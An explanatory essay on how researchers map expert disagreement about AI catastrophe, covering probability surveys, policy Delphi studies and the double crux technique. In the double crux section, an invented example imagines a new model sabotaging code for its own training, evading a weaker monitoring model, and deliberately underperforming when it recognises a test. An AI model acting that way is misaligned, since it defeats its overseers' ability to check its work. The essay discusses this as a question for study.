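# Mapping Disagreement about AI Risk: Policy Delphi, Double Crux, Argument Maps and Adversarial Collaboration

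## What there is to find out when experts disagree about AI risk

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Some put the chance near zero and others near certainty. The dispute matters for policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Researchers usually measure the disagreement by asking people for a probability. A smaller body of work examines the reasons behind the probabilities, using multi-round surveys, structured conversations, written debates, argument diagrams and joint projects between opponents.

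Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk suggests that the models probably reproduce something like an average of what people have written. If that is right, people who ask a chatbot about the risk won't learn from its estimate how much experts disagree.

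### What one number leaves out

Suppose that on a panel of eleven experts, five put the risk at 1%, five at 60%, and one at 10%. The median, the middle answer when ranked by size, is 10%, but only one expert gave that answer. A panel whose members all answer between 8% and 12% can have the same median, so a minister who hears only "10%" cannot tell whether the experts are split or close to agreement. The split panel's median would also jump from 10% to 60% if one expert moved from 1% to 60%.

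Publishing every answer fixes this, but it doesn't show when people give the same number for different reasons. Say Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that someone this century will build an AI system able to overpower humanity, and a 20% chance that such a system, once built, would do it. Ben puts the first chance at 20% and the second at 50%. Both therefore put the overall risk at 10%. If a company built such a system tomorrow, Ana's estimate would rise to 20% and Ben's to 50%.

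Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a probability also mixes evidence with ignorance. In the paper's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank, so one sixth of the die certainly favours a star, two sixths certainly count against it, and you know nothing about the other half. Lohn proposes that experts split their view of AI catastrophe in the same way, into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), with the three shares adding up to one. The probability is then C / (C + N), which for the die is 1/3. Ignorance drops out of this formula, so an expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives the same 25% probability as an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and almost total ignorance.

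Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25% and a "skeptical" group at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. Both groups could have the same C of 0.0005, if the skeptics' N were 0.4995 and the concerned group's 0.0015. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and differ over the case against it and over how much they know. We therefore can't tell from the two probabilities alone where the groups disagree. Nobody asked the groups for these shares, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to a difference over the case for catastrophe too.

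Some of the spread is probably due to people defining the same words differently. "P(doom)" is the common shorthand for a person's estimate, and according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The more careful term is "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss, but it still leaves open which losses count. Someone who expects AI systems to take charge of the world and leave most people alive would give a high estimate on the 2023 question, which counts disempowerment, and a low one on a question about extinction alone.

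### Cruxes, hidden assumptions and worldview clusters

A claim is a crux if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the question in dispute. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, contains a possible crux. It asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and to explain their estimates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach that size, since some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

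Suppose a forecaster at 1% counts on governments to heed such warnings. That belief is a crux for her if losing it would move her to, say, 10%. If she would stay at 1% because she also doubts that AI could kill on that scale, the belief is not a crux, however often she brings it up. Two opponents have a double crux when they disagree about a claim that is a crux for both, and settling it should move at least one of them. The institute's written reasons cannot show whether the warnings are a crux for anybody, because that requires asking forecasters how their forecasts would change if they changed their minds about the warnings.

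We can measure this with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another does or does not happen. The median expert in the institute's survey put the chance of the catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two forecasters accept both figures, treat slow and rapid as the only possibilities, and disagree only about which is coming. If one gives rapid progress a 90% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 9.2% and 2.8%. Even if one were certain of rapid progress and the other of slow, their forecasts would be 10% and 2%, a factor of five apart. The comparison with Lohn's 250-fold gap is rough, since the outcomes differ, but it suggests that disagreement about the pace of progress cannot account for most of a gap that large. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*,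 an article on the institute's earlier research, reports that both sides gave "powerful AI" a chance of around 90% by 2100, so different views on whether such AI will arrive this century can hardly explain their disagreement about risk.

Turning a crux into a question that events can settle is harder than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert and superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The company had already released them, so the suspension did not count. Someone whose crux was whether governments will act when they get scared might still reasonably have changed their view.

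Hidden assumptions, the premises an argument depends on without stating, are harder to uncover because the people who hold them often find them too obvious to mention. In the same survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share reasoned that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Forecasters who gave it a small share rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two forecasters could agree exactly on the probability of a pandemic whose makers used a chatbot for part of the laboratory work, yet disagree about whether to count it as an AI risk. Their disagreement about AI risk would then be partly about classification, and evidence about what AI can do would not be enough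 to resolve it.

The institute could identify the premise in this survey because it collected written reasons. Lohn points to a premise about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which people are less likely to volunteer when explaining a forecast. In the study with the 250-fold gap, the concerned group gave weight to such arguments, and the skeptics tended to distrust them.

A worldview cluster is a group of people who answer many questions in similar ways, which suggests that they share background assumptions. For example, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found one group of experts who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent. 80,000 Hours describes a similar split in views of the world at large. Skeptics tend to expect gradual change and to think society is resilient, while concerned experts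 expect more abrupt shifts. It also says opinions differ on how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

A crux is part of one person's reasoning, so a long interview may uncover an expert's crux without showing whether anyone else shares it. Clusters appear only across many people and many questions. A survey of hundreds of people may reveal them but still leave unclear which belief supports the others, or whether the members of a cluster have simply read the same authors.

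### Describing a dispute, understanding an opponent, changing a belief

Finding any of these things is different from getting people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament described a disagreement well but did little to resolve it. AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. 80,000 Hours reports that the groups converged very little after extensive debate.

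A description needs a known group of people, a stated question and a faithful record of the answers. The choice of question matters more than one might expect. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI. The survey, which Tech Brew (2025) dates to the summer of 2024, concluded that the existential threat is not the main worry for most researchers. This is compatible with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain. Someone who read only one of the two surveys would get a different picture of the profession from someone who read only the other.

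A person's claim to understand an opponent better is weak evidence that they do. A better test is to have each side summarize the other's position and revise the summary until the opponent accepts it. It helps to collect a summary before the discussion too, because some people could already have written an acceptable one. A stricter test would be to have each side predict the opponent's answers to questions they haven't yet discussed. Someone can pass all of these tests without changing their forecast, but the better understanding is still useful if the next argument starts from what the opponent thinks.

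To show that a belief changed, researchers have to measure it in the same people before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard talk on the dangers of AI. Among the 89 attendees who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had no comparison group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without attending. They note that an audience that has just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher number. Adding a group that heard a talk on something else would not remove that pressure, but asking attendees again a month later might show how much of the rise lasts.

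Over longer periods, the danger is that everybody's views drift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. People running a discussion project during those months could have recorded a rise and attributed it to the discussion. They would have needed a comparison group to tell how much of the rise the discussion caused.

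Delphi studies have a related problem. A Delphi study surveys experts over several rounds, usually anonymously, and gives them feedback on the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports one with 272 experts, which ran for three rounds in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan. The design records a first and last answer from everyone who stays to the end. But someone who moves towards the group's answer may have been persuaded by a good argument or may just dislike being the outlier, and the numbers look the same either way. Anonymity reduces the social pressure, but participants can still be drawn towards the majority's answer.

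The direction in which people change their forecasts also matters. If concerned and skeptical participants all raise their forecasts by the same factor, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts stays the same even though their beliefs have changed. A forecast can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. Ana could accept both of Ben's figures and still answer 10%, and a study that recorded only her final probability would show no change in her views.

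### Who took part

All of this depends on whom the researchers asked, since studies use "AI experts" to mean different groups. Some recruit AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the work because the danger worried them. Others recruit machine-learning researchers, most of whom work on something else, and many mix both with policy specialists or superforecasters. In Field's sample of 111, about 9% were safety researchers. The institute's regular panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters, and the experts in the 2025 Delphi study ranged from AI researchers to governance specialists. The average answer in a mixed sample depends on how many people from each group responded, and a shift between two surveys may mean only that different people replied.

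Which group is more worried also depends on the question. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction than AI experts did. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage is by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The label "skeptics" therefore fits superforecasters only on extinction, not on smaller disasters. Interpreting each study requires knowing who took part and exactly what they were asked.

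Surveys miss people who decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that a leading researcher declined to join the survey series behind the 2023 figures because of how it framed the subject. Someone who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to ask about also disagrees with the concerned camp, but a distribution of probabilities doesn't show that disagreement.

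## Policy Delphi: a 2024 study of European AI governance, compared with Delphi studies that rank risks

A policy Delphi collects views on what governments should do about AI, which people may hold firmly even if they refuse to estimate the chance of extinction. Its organisers pick a panel that they expect to disagree and ask it to rate possible policies, with written reasons, over several rounds. They want the best case for each side, so that a minister who reads the results can choose a policy knowing her options and the objections to them.

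### How Turoff designed it

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), written at RAND, the American policy research organisation, presented the original Delphi method as a way to get opinions from experts for use in forecasting. In 1969 Murray Turoff, an operations researcher at the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, introduced a version for policy disputes, which he described in print in 1970. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), he explains that earlier studies had tended to put technical questions to experts with similar backgrounds and look for agreement. He argues that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate what a safety rule would cost, but her estimate doesn't settle whether the rule is worth the money. Turoff therefore wanted ten to fifty people to set out the options and arguments before a smaller committee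 met to decide.

The organisers first recruit informed people from different sides of the issue. Turoff suggests adding a couple of devil's advocates who tend to raise unexpected points. Panellists don't learn who gave which answer, so a junior official can contradict a senior one, and either can drop a position without embarrassment.

Next, the organisers write short statements of possible policies, and panellists can add their own. Each statement should contain only one proposal. If a statement reads "license large AI developers and make them pay for accidents", a panellist who wants only the second half cannot express that.

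Panellists then rate each policy separately for desirability and feasibility. The scales in Linstone and Turoff have four grades and no neutral one, although panellists can answer "no judgment". Turoff thought that neutral answers told the organisers very little, and that people who have to lean one way will think harder about why. Policies that many panellists rate as desirable but unfeasible usually lead to a discussion, which sometimes produces a new proposal.

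Panellists also give reasons for their positions, and the panel rates those reasons for importance and for confidence that they are true. The two ratings can differ. For example, a panellist might doubt that a pause in one country would just hand the lead to another, but still rate the argument as very important because ministers who believe it will vote against any pause.

Finally, the organisers tell the panel which items split it into opposing camps and which drew answers from across the scale, ask for more comments on these items, and hold another vote. The full sequence would take five rounds. Most organisers need only three or four because they write the obvious options themselves and ask for reasons from the start, but policies that panellists propose during the study then get less scrutiny.

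Turoff thought the third round mattered most when people felt strongly. Such panellists often assume their opponents haven't understood the problem, and write a few comments to correct them. When the next results show that the opposition remains, they realise their opponents think they have good reasons, and start to argue more carefully. He bases this on experience and gives no data. If he is right, a study that stops after two rounds will miss many of the best arguments. He also saw some panels move from disagreement to agreement, and others go the opposite way as people discovered that the issue was more complicated than they had thought.

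This creates a lot of work. In an early policy Delphi in 1970, the Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND gave a panel about seventy items on civil defence. For some items, panellists had to circle "should" or "should not", and they also wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides. According to Linstone and Turoff, the panellists produced about eight times as much material as they had received. Organisers have to condense all this, which gives them a lot of power over which arguments survive. But Turoff found it painful to wade through a 1968 study on national priorities whose staff had reproduced their distinguished panel's comments in full.

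### What feedback can do to a split panel

In an ordinary Delphi study, panellists usually see feedback showing where the middle of the group is. John Ludlow's chapter in Linstone and Turoff describes one such study, in which researchers in Michigan asked panels to forecast social and economic trends for a region on the Great Lakes. Before the second round, the researchers showed panellists the median forecast, the range that contained the middle half of the answers, and some of the comments. They asked anyone whose new estimate fell outside the earlier range to defend it briefly. This lets the majority consider an outlier's argument, which is useful if the outlier knows something they don't. But panellists inside the range didn't have to defend their estimates, so the easiest way to finish the questionnaire was to move inside it. Answers converged in most early Delphi studies, though in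 a few they gathered around two separate values.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, two panels of ten people rate how desirable it would be to require a government licence for very large AI training runs, from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable).

| Rating | Panel A | Panel B, round one | Panel B, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
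| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Almost everyone in Panel A is lukewarm about licences. Panel B has the same mean, but half its members strongly want licences and half think they would be a disaster. Suppose the organisers tell Panel B only that its mean was 3, and each member moves one point towards it. The spread halves, although nobody has heard an argument. Every rating is now within one point of the median, so organisers who defined consensus that way would announce that the panel had reached it, even though no member chose the middle answer.

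A histogram would have shown Panel B's members that they were split five against five. The Michigan researchers' range, which would have run from 1 to 5, would at least have suggested a split. Turoff also wanted organisers to check whether a split follows people's backgrounds, and recommended a measure that J. B. Schneider used in a study of transport planning around Seattle. The organisers work out the average rating in each subgroup, then add up the differences between every pair of averages, ignoring minus signs. If the five supporters in Panel B are all officials and the five opponents all work for AI companies, the score is 5 − 1 = 4. If the panel has four officials and six company employees, and each group is evenly divided, the panel is just as split but the score is 0, because where people work doesn't help to explain the split.

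Panel B's members moved towards the middle from both ends, as we would expect from people who dislike standing out, whereas a good argument for licences should mostly push ratings up. But the direction of movement is weak evidence, because a lone supporter who gives in to nine opponents lowers the mean just as a good argument against licences would. Organisers could learn more by asking everyone who changes a rating which comment changed it, or by sending out the comments one round before the numbers. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) warns that researchers who test Delphi in the laboratory often collect a single figure from each person and leave out the written justifications. Any conformity they find may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when panellists read each other's reasons.

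### The European study

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, and in April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to take part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in all, about one in seven of those invited. The first-round panel had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers and two people from industry.

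In the first round, panellists rated eight statements about the future for probability and desirability. They also ranked lists of issues, and every question had a box for reasons. The second round had 12 new questions, mostly about how important particular measures were and which policies the EU should pursue. Ojanen and colleagues departed from Turoff's advice by using five-point scales with a neutral midpoint.

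The main finding is a gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. Most panellists wanted strong global institutions for governing AI to exist by the end of the decade (86% rated this desirable or very desirable), but only a little over a quarter thought it likely. Most also favoured new ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions about AI, but doubted that the EU would create them. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, which 86% considered undesirable.

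A single question about support for each policy would have hidden this gap. Two people who argue about an AI treaty may both want one and disagree only about whether governments would sign it. If so, evidence about diplomacy might settle their argument, but evidence about what AI systems can do probably won't.

The separate ratings still didn't capture trade-offs. Several panellists praised citizen participation in their comments, yet it came last when panellists had to rank it against other priorities, such as testing the safety of advanced models. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have lowered its rank. Panellists may also have valued participation but considered the other priorities more urgent.

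Ojanen and colleagues measured agreement on a statement by adding the shares of two neighbouring answers, with thresholds of 80%, 70% and 60% for high, medium and low consensus. But one of those answers can be the neutral one. For example, 41% of respondents said governments were unlikely to severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds in the next few years, and 41% chose the neutral answer. The total of 82% counts as high consensus, though half of these people hadn't taken a side.

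The labels are even less helpful for finding disputes. When panellists rated the desirability of the same restrictions, 48% were in favour, 24% were against and the rest were neutral. This counts as low consensus because the "desirable" and neutral answers together reach 67%. The panel leaned more clearly one way on whether the EU should proactively regulate chips and computing power, with 58% in favour and 21% against. Yet this result counts as no consensus, because no two neighbouring answers together reached 60%. The full distributions, which Ojanen and colleagues publish, are a better guide than the labels to which proposal is more divisive.

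The panellists' written reasons showed a disagreement that was mostly hidden in their ratings. They gave similar answers when they rated the size of the risks from AI on a five-point scale (mean 3.95, standard deviation 0.65), but their comments showed that some were thinking of harms to society in the near and medium term and others of long-term threats to human survival. One wrote that the major risk was concentrated power and that a focus on safety was not enough. Another found talk about safety partly reductive, but thought it might make international cooperation possible. When panellists could choose up to three main risks to democratic societies, 55% chose the concentration of power in AI companies and 23% chose the safety and security of advanced systems.

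This is the kind of finding a policy Delphi should produce, but the researchers reached it themselves by sorting the comments into themes after each round. In Turoff's design, the panel would have rated the argument about concentrated power, and people who worry about human survival would have had to answer it.

The study can't show whether anybody changed their mind, because nobody answered the same question twice. Ojanen and colleagues mentioned some general findings from the first round in the second questionnaire but did not present the full results. Seven of the 19 people in the second round were new. The researchers chose this design because they wanted as many viewpoints as possible, and because newcomers couldn't have revised answers they had never given. They saw no systematic differences between the ratings of newcomers and returning panellists, but with groups of seven and 12,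 only a very large difference would have stood out.

That seems a reasonable choice for a study meant to collect opinions. But it removes the step in which people read what their opponents wrote and vote again, which leaves a policy Delphi close to two ordinary surveys with comment boxes. It also leaves no chance to see the effect Turoff described, where strongly committed people start to take the other side seriously in the third round.

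### Ranking 24 risks with 272 experts

Noetel's team instead used a three-round Delphi study to work out which AI risks deserve the most attention. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 34 people were eligible to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%.

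Noetel's team gave its experts more feedback than the Michigan panels received. Before the second and third rounds, it sent them histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. At least one expert used the comments to argue with others who had written that biased AI comes from developers' choices about data and training. This expert dismissed the point as wishful thinking and compared holding developers responsible to blaming a knife manufacturer for stabbings. So some of the debate that Turoff wanted took place in an ordinary Delphi study, though only where an expert chose to reply.

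It is hard to tell whether the debate changed anyone's mind. The paper gives one set of ratings for each risk, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart that accompanies the study, uses the third-round answers. Neither includes the first-round answers for comparison. The later questionnaires also came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, so keeping them took the least work. This probably reduced the pull of the majority, but it may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers in response to a good argument. Noetel's team has released its data, so others may be able to compare the rounds.

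Much of the disagreement disappears when the team summarises the ratings. The team first turns each distribution into one number by averaging the levels of harm, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. In MIT FutureTech's worked example, a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic scores 2.55. An expert who is certain of substantial harm and an expert who puts half her points on negligible and half on catastrophic both give a score of 3, though they would presumably want very different policies.

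The second step averages across experts, so a mean of 21.5% could hide a split like Panel B's. Noetel's team reports the average distribution for each risk and interprets its width as a sign that experts are unsure how large the harm will be. The width alone can't establish that, because confident experts who disagree with each other could produce the same distribution.

The team reports that experts "diverge sharply" over how probable a catastrophe is, and that they disagree more about risks without historical precedents, including AI systems that pursue goals of their own. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's collection of interactive charts, shows how the answers are spread over the five levels and includes comments. When the experts had to choose their three biggest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk. A reader who sees only the headline percentages would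 probably expect much more agreement.

Noetel's team set a stricter test of consensus for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and a majority had to match the median exactly. The paper defines this majority as more than 60% in its methods section but more than 50% in its supplement. The exact-match requirement would have ruled out the false consensus in Panel B.

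The test favours extreme answers. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The team concludes that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The pattern is partly a result of the rating scale. The top rating is 5, so a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, which almost automatically meets the supplement's 50% condition, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3.

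Noetel's team also distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Experts who disagree about how exposed cloud computing companies are to a risk disagree mostly about facts, and better data could bring them closer. Whether those companies should be responsible for the risk is mostly a question of values, and more data may not help. The team suggests that opponents could try joint research projects on the disputes its method did not resolve.

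### RAND's panel, and why its ratings moved

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in AI technology and policy in three rounds in January and February 2025. They asked about 11 kinds of measures that might prevent an AI catastrophe. By the end, the panel had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most of these measures.

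Persuasion or conformity could explain this, but so could events outside the study. President Trump took office on January 20, 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day. This might well have led an expert to lower her estimate of what the federal government would do, even if she had never read another panellist's comment.

The results also leave open how divided the panel was. Romanosky and colleagues describe most of the measures as "of uncertain desirability and feasibility", which could mean that most panellists were unsure or that they were split. If they were unsure, more research might help a legislator, but if they were split, she should expect opposition.

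### Who is on the panel, and what exactly they rate

The American and European panels seem to disagree about regulation, but both could be right about their own governments. Romanosky and colleagues found that their experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions least promising. In the European study, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. The Americans were judging measures in a country where they thought broad federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. Shortly after the EU had adopted a major AI law, the Europeans were saying what it ought to do.

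The panels also had different members. Only one person from industry answered the European questionnaire that asked about self-regulation, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the panel more favourable to regulation. In Noetel's study, some experts volunteered through a public form, and the team accepts that such volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk.

Turoff would reply that a policy Delphi isn't an opinion poll. If its purpose is to list the arguments, one capable advocate for each position may be enough, and it doesn't matter that 29 people can't represent European experts in general. On this view, we should take the European study's comments more seriously than its percentages. This defence only works when every important position has an advocate, and one respondent from industry is not much to rely on for the best case for self-regulation.

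Wording can change the results as much as the choice of panel. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on 27 safety measures. Outside audits of AI models before release were among the three strongest, with more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk, but mandatory audits were among the weakest measures in RAND's study. The word "mandatory" may explain much of the difference. The 2024 survey's focus on technical feasibility may also matter, because an audit can be technically easy even if Congress would never require it.

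Noetel's team faced a similar difficulty because it described the world with practical safeguards in a single sentence, fearing that a detailed scenario would steer the answers. The team admits that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. Two experts could give different chances of catastrophe in that world simply because one pictured strict licensing and the other a few voluntary promises.

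Turoff knew that small changes in wording could swing a vote. Linstone and Turoff advise organisers to test their questions on colleagues first, and to let panellists propose new wordings, which the panel then votes on as separate items. If a panel rejects "mandatory audits" and accepts "audits", the organisers learn that it objects to making audits mandatory. The extra items make the questionnaire longer, and busy people are more likely to abandon a long one.

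Dropout can make a panel appear to move towards agreement when nobody has changed their mind. If three of the five opponents of licences in Panel B left after the first round and nobody else changed their rating, the mean would rise from 3 to about 3.9. Turoff warned that dissenters often drop out when organisers don't explore their views, so those who leave may be the people whose answers matter most to a study of disagreement. Noetel's team kept 214 of its 272 experts to the end, which is good for three long questionnaires, but the loss of the other 58 could still affect the results if they had something in common. Organisers can check by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who stayed. If the two sets are similar, departures are unlikely to explain much of a later shift.

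### Policy Delphi and AI safety researchers

None of these studies is a policy Delphi among AI safety researchers. Ojanen and colleagues believe theirs was the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself, but they recruited people who work on European digital policy. RAND's study is close in subject, since it covered catastrophic harm and both desirability and feasibility, but its panel combined experts in technology and policy. Many safety researchers probably took part in Noetel's study. Of its 272 panelists, 125 claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions participants from the Korean and British AI safety institutes. But the panelists rated risks, and nobody asked them to build the best case for and against a policy.

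A study of this kind would be fairly cheap to run. It might start with the statement "AI companies should not let AI systems design their successors until outsiders can check what goals those systems have". Some researchers would presumably call this desirable but unfeasible, because competitors would carry on. Others might call it undesirable, because they expect to need AI systems' help to solve the safety problem in time. An average rating would combine these two objections, even though an agreement between governments might weaken only the first.

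Anonymity would be harder to protect than in Brussels, because many safety researchers have argued with each other online for years and may quickly recognise a colleague's favourite argument. The organisers could paraphrase the comments, but then panellists would have to trust them not to weaken the arguments. They could reduce this problem by letting each panellist approve the paraphrase of their own comment before the others read it.

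The organisers would also need to add a question that Turoff's scales don't include, because a researcher can rate an argument as important and true even if it isn't a crux for her. They could ask how she would rate the policy without that argument.

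## Double crux: a conversation technique that looks for one shared deciding question

In double crux, two people who disagree stop trying to refute each other and look for their own cruxes, hoping to find one they share and can investigate together. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, who taught there, explained it in *Double crux* (2017) and hoped it would help people think about subjects as hard as existential risk.

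### What it assumes

CFAR's copy of the essay says both people must accept that they might be wrong, assume that the other person has understandable reasons, want to know the truth, and think that a well-defined question has a true answer even if nobody can find it. These conditions are hard to meet in the middle of an argument. Double crux asks people to point out which of their beliefs matter most, but people who want to win have good reason to hide this, and may mention the important belief only among many lesser ones.

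The version in CFAR's handbook, also called *Double Crux*, cites a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them perfectly on the evidence each receives. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then those two probabilities must be equal, even if their evidence differs.

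Sabien takes a disagreement as a sign that one person knows something the other doesn't, or that they reason differently. That is a good reason to look for the source of the disagreement, but Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't imply that there is only one. The theorem also doesn't apply to people who start with different probabilities, as may well be the case in many disputes about AI risk, where there are no past catastrophes to count.

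### The procedure, with an invented example

Ruth and Omar work at an AI company. Ruth thinks AI systems will probably escape human control, and Omar thinks they probably won't.

They first have to make the disagreement specific. CFAR advises people to define their terms, find a test case and, where possible, argue about what to do. Ruth and Omar find they disagree about a plan for next year, in which the company's newest model would write code for its own training system and an older, weaker model would check the code for sabotage. Omar supports the plan and Ruth opposes it. Some disputes disappear at this stage because the two sides were using the same words differently. Sabien mentions CIA analysts who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

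Next, Ruth and Omar each look for their own cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's. CFAR admits this step is the weakest part of its teaching. Some people can easily say what their view depends on, while others feel their view is just obvious. CFAR suggests that people who get stuck describe the better world they expect if they get their way, and then ask why it would be better.

Omar's first reason is that competitors will use their models like this anyway. But when he imagines that every competitor has promised not to, he still supports the plan, because it would save his team months of work. The argument about competitors isn't a crux for him, so Ruth would waste her time refuting it. Ruth's main reason for opposing the plan is that the new model might hide flaws that the older one would miss.

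They now need to check whether they share this crux. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, describes four moves for a facilitator. First, the facilitator repeats Ruth's point until she agrees that it is what she meant. Second, the facilitator asks whether she would support the plan if the older model could catch the sabotage, and she says yes. Third, the facilitator asks Omar whether he thinks the older model would miss the sabotage, and he says no. Fourth, the facilitator asks whether he would oppose the plan if the model did miss it. He says yes, so they have a double crux. Tyre warns that each move can take fifteen minutes and that real answers are often less convenient.

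CFAR counts this as success even though nobody knows yet who is right. Ruth and Omar both accept that the company should go ahead only if the older model would catch the sabotage, so they can now look for evidence. Engineers could tell a copy of the new model to hide flaws in 200 pieces of code, then count how many the older model finds without too many false alarms. Ruth agrees to support the plan if the older model finds at least 190, and Omar agrees to oppose it if the older model finds fewer than 160. A result in between would not resolve their disagreement, so they might want to narrow that gap first.

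Before anyone runs the test, both should imagine the result going against them and see whether they have doubts they haven't mentioned. Ruth imagines that the older model finds 198 flaws, and realises she would still be worried. A model trying to sabotage its training might recognise the test and hide its flaws badly on purpose. Her crux is therefore closer to whether the company can tell that a model is trying its hardest, so they repeat the process with that claim. Without this step, they might have spent weeks on an experiment that could change only Omar's mind.

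Ruth and Omar end up with a better question, but it is far from their original disagreement. They could agree on the coding plan and still put the chance that AI systems escape control at 60% and 5%.

A commenter on Tyre's post pointed out that a claim can also pass the crux test without being the reason for a belief. Suppose someone thinks AI is dangerous because of a technical argument, and concludes from it that most experts are worried. If she learned that most experts aren't worried, she might well change her mind about the danger, but she still wouldn't know what was wrong with the technical argument.

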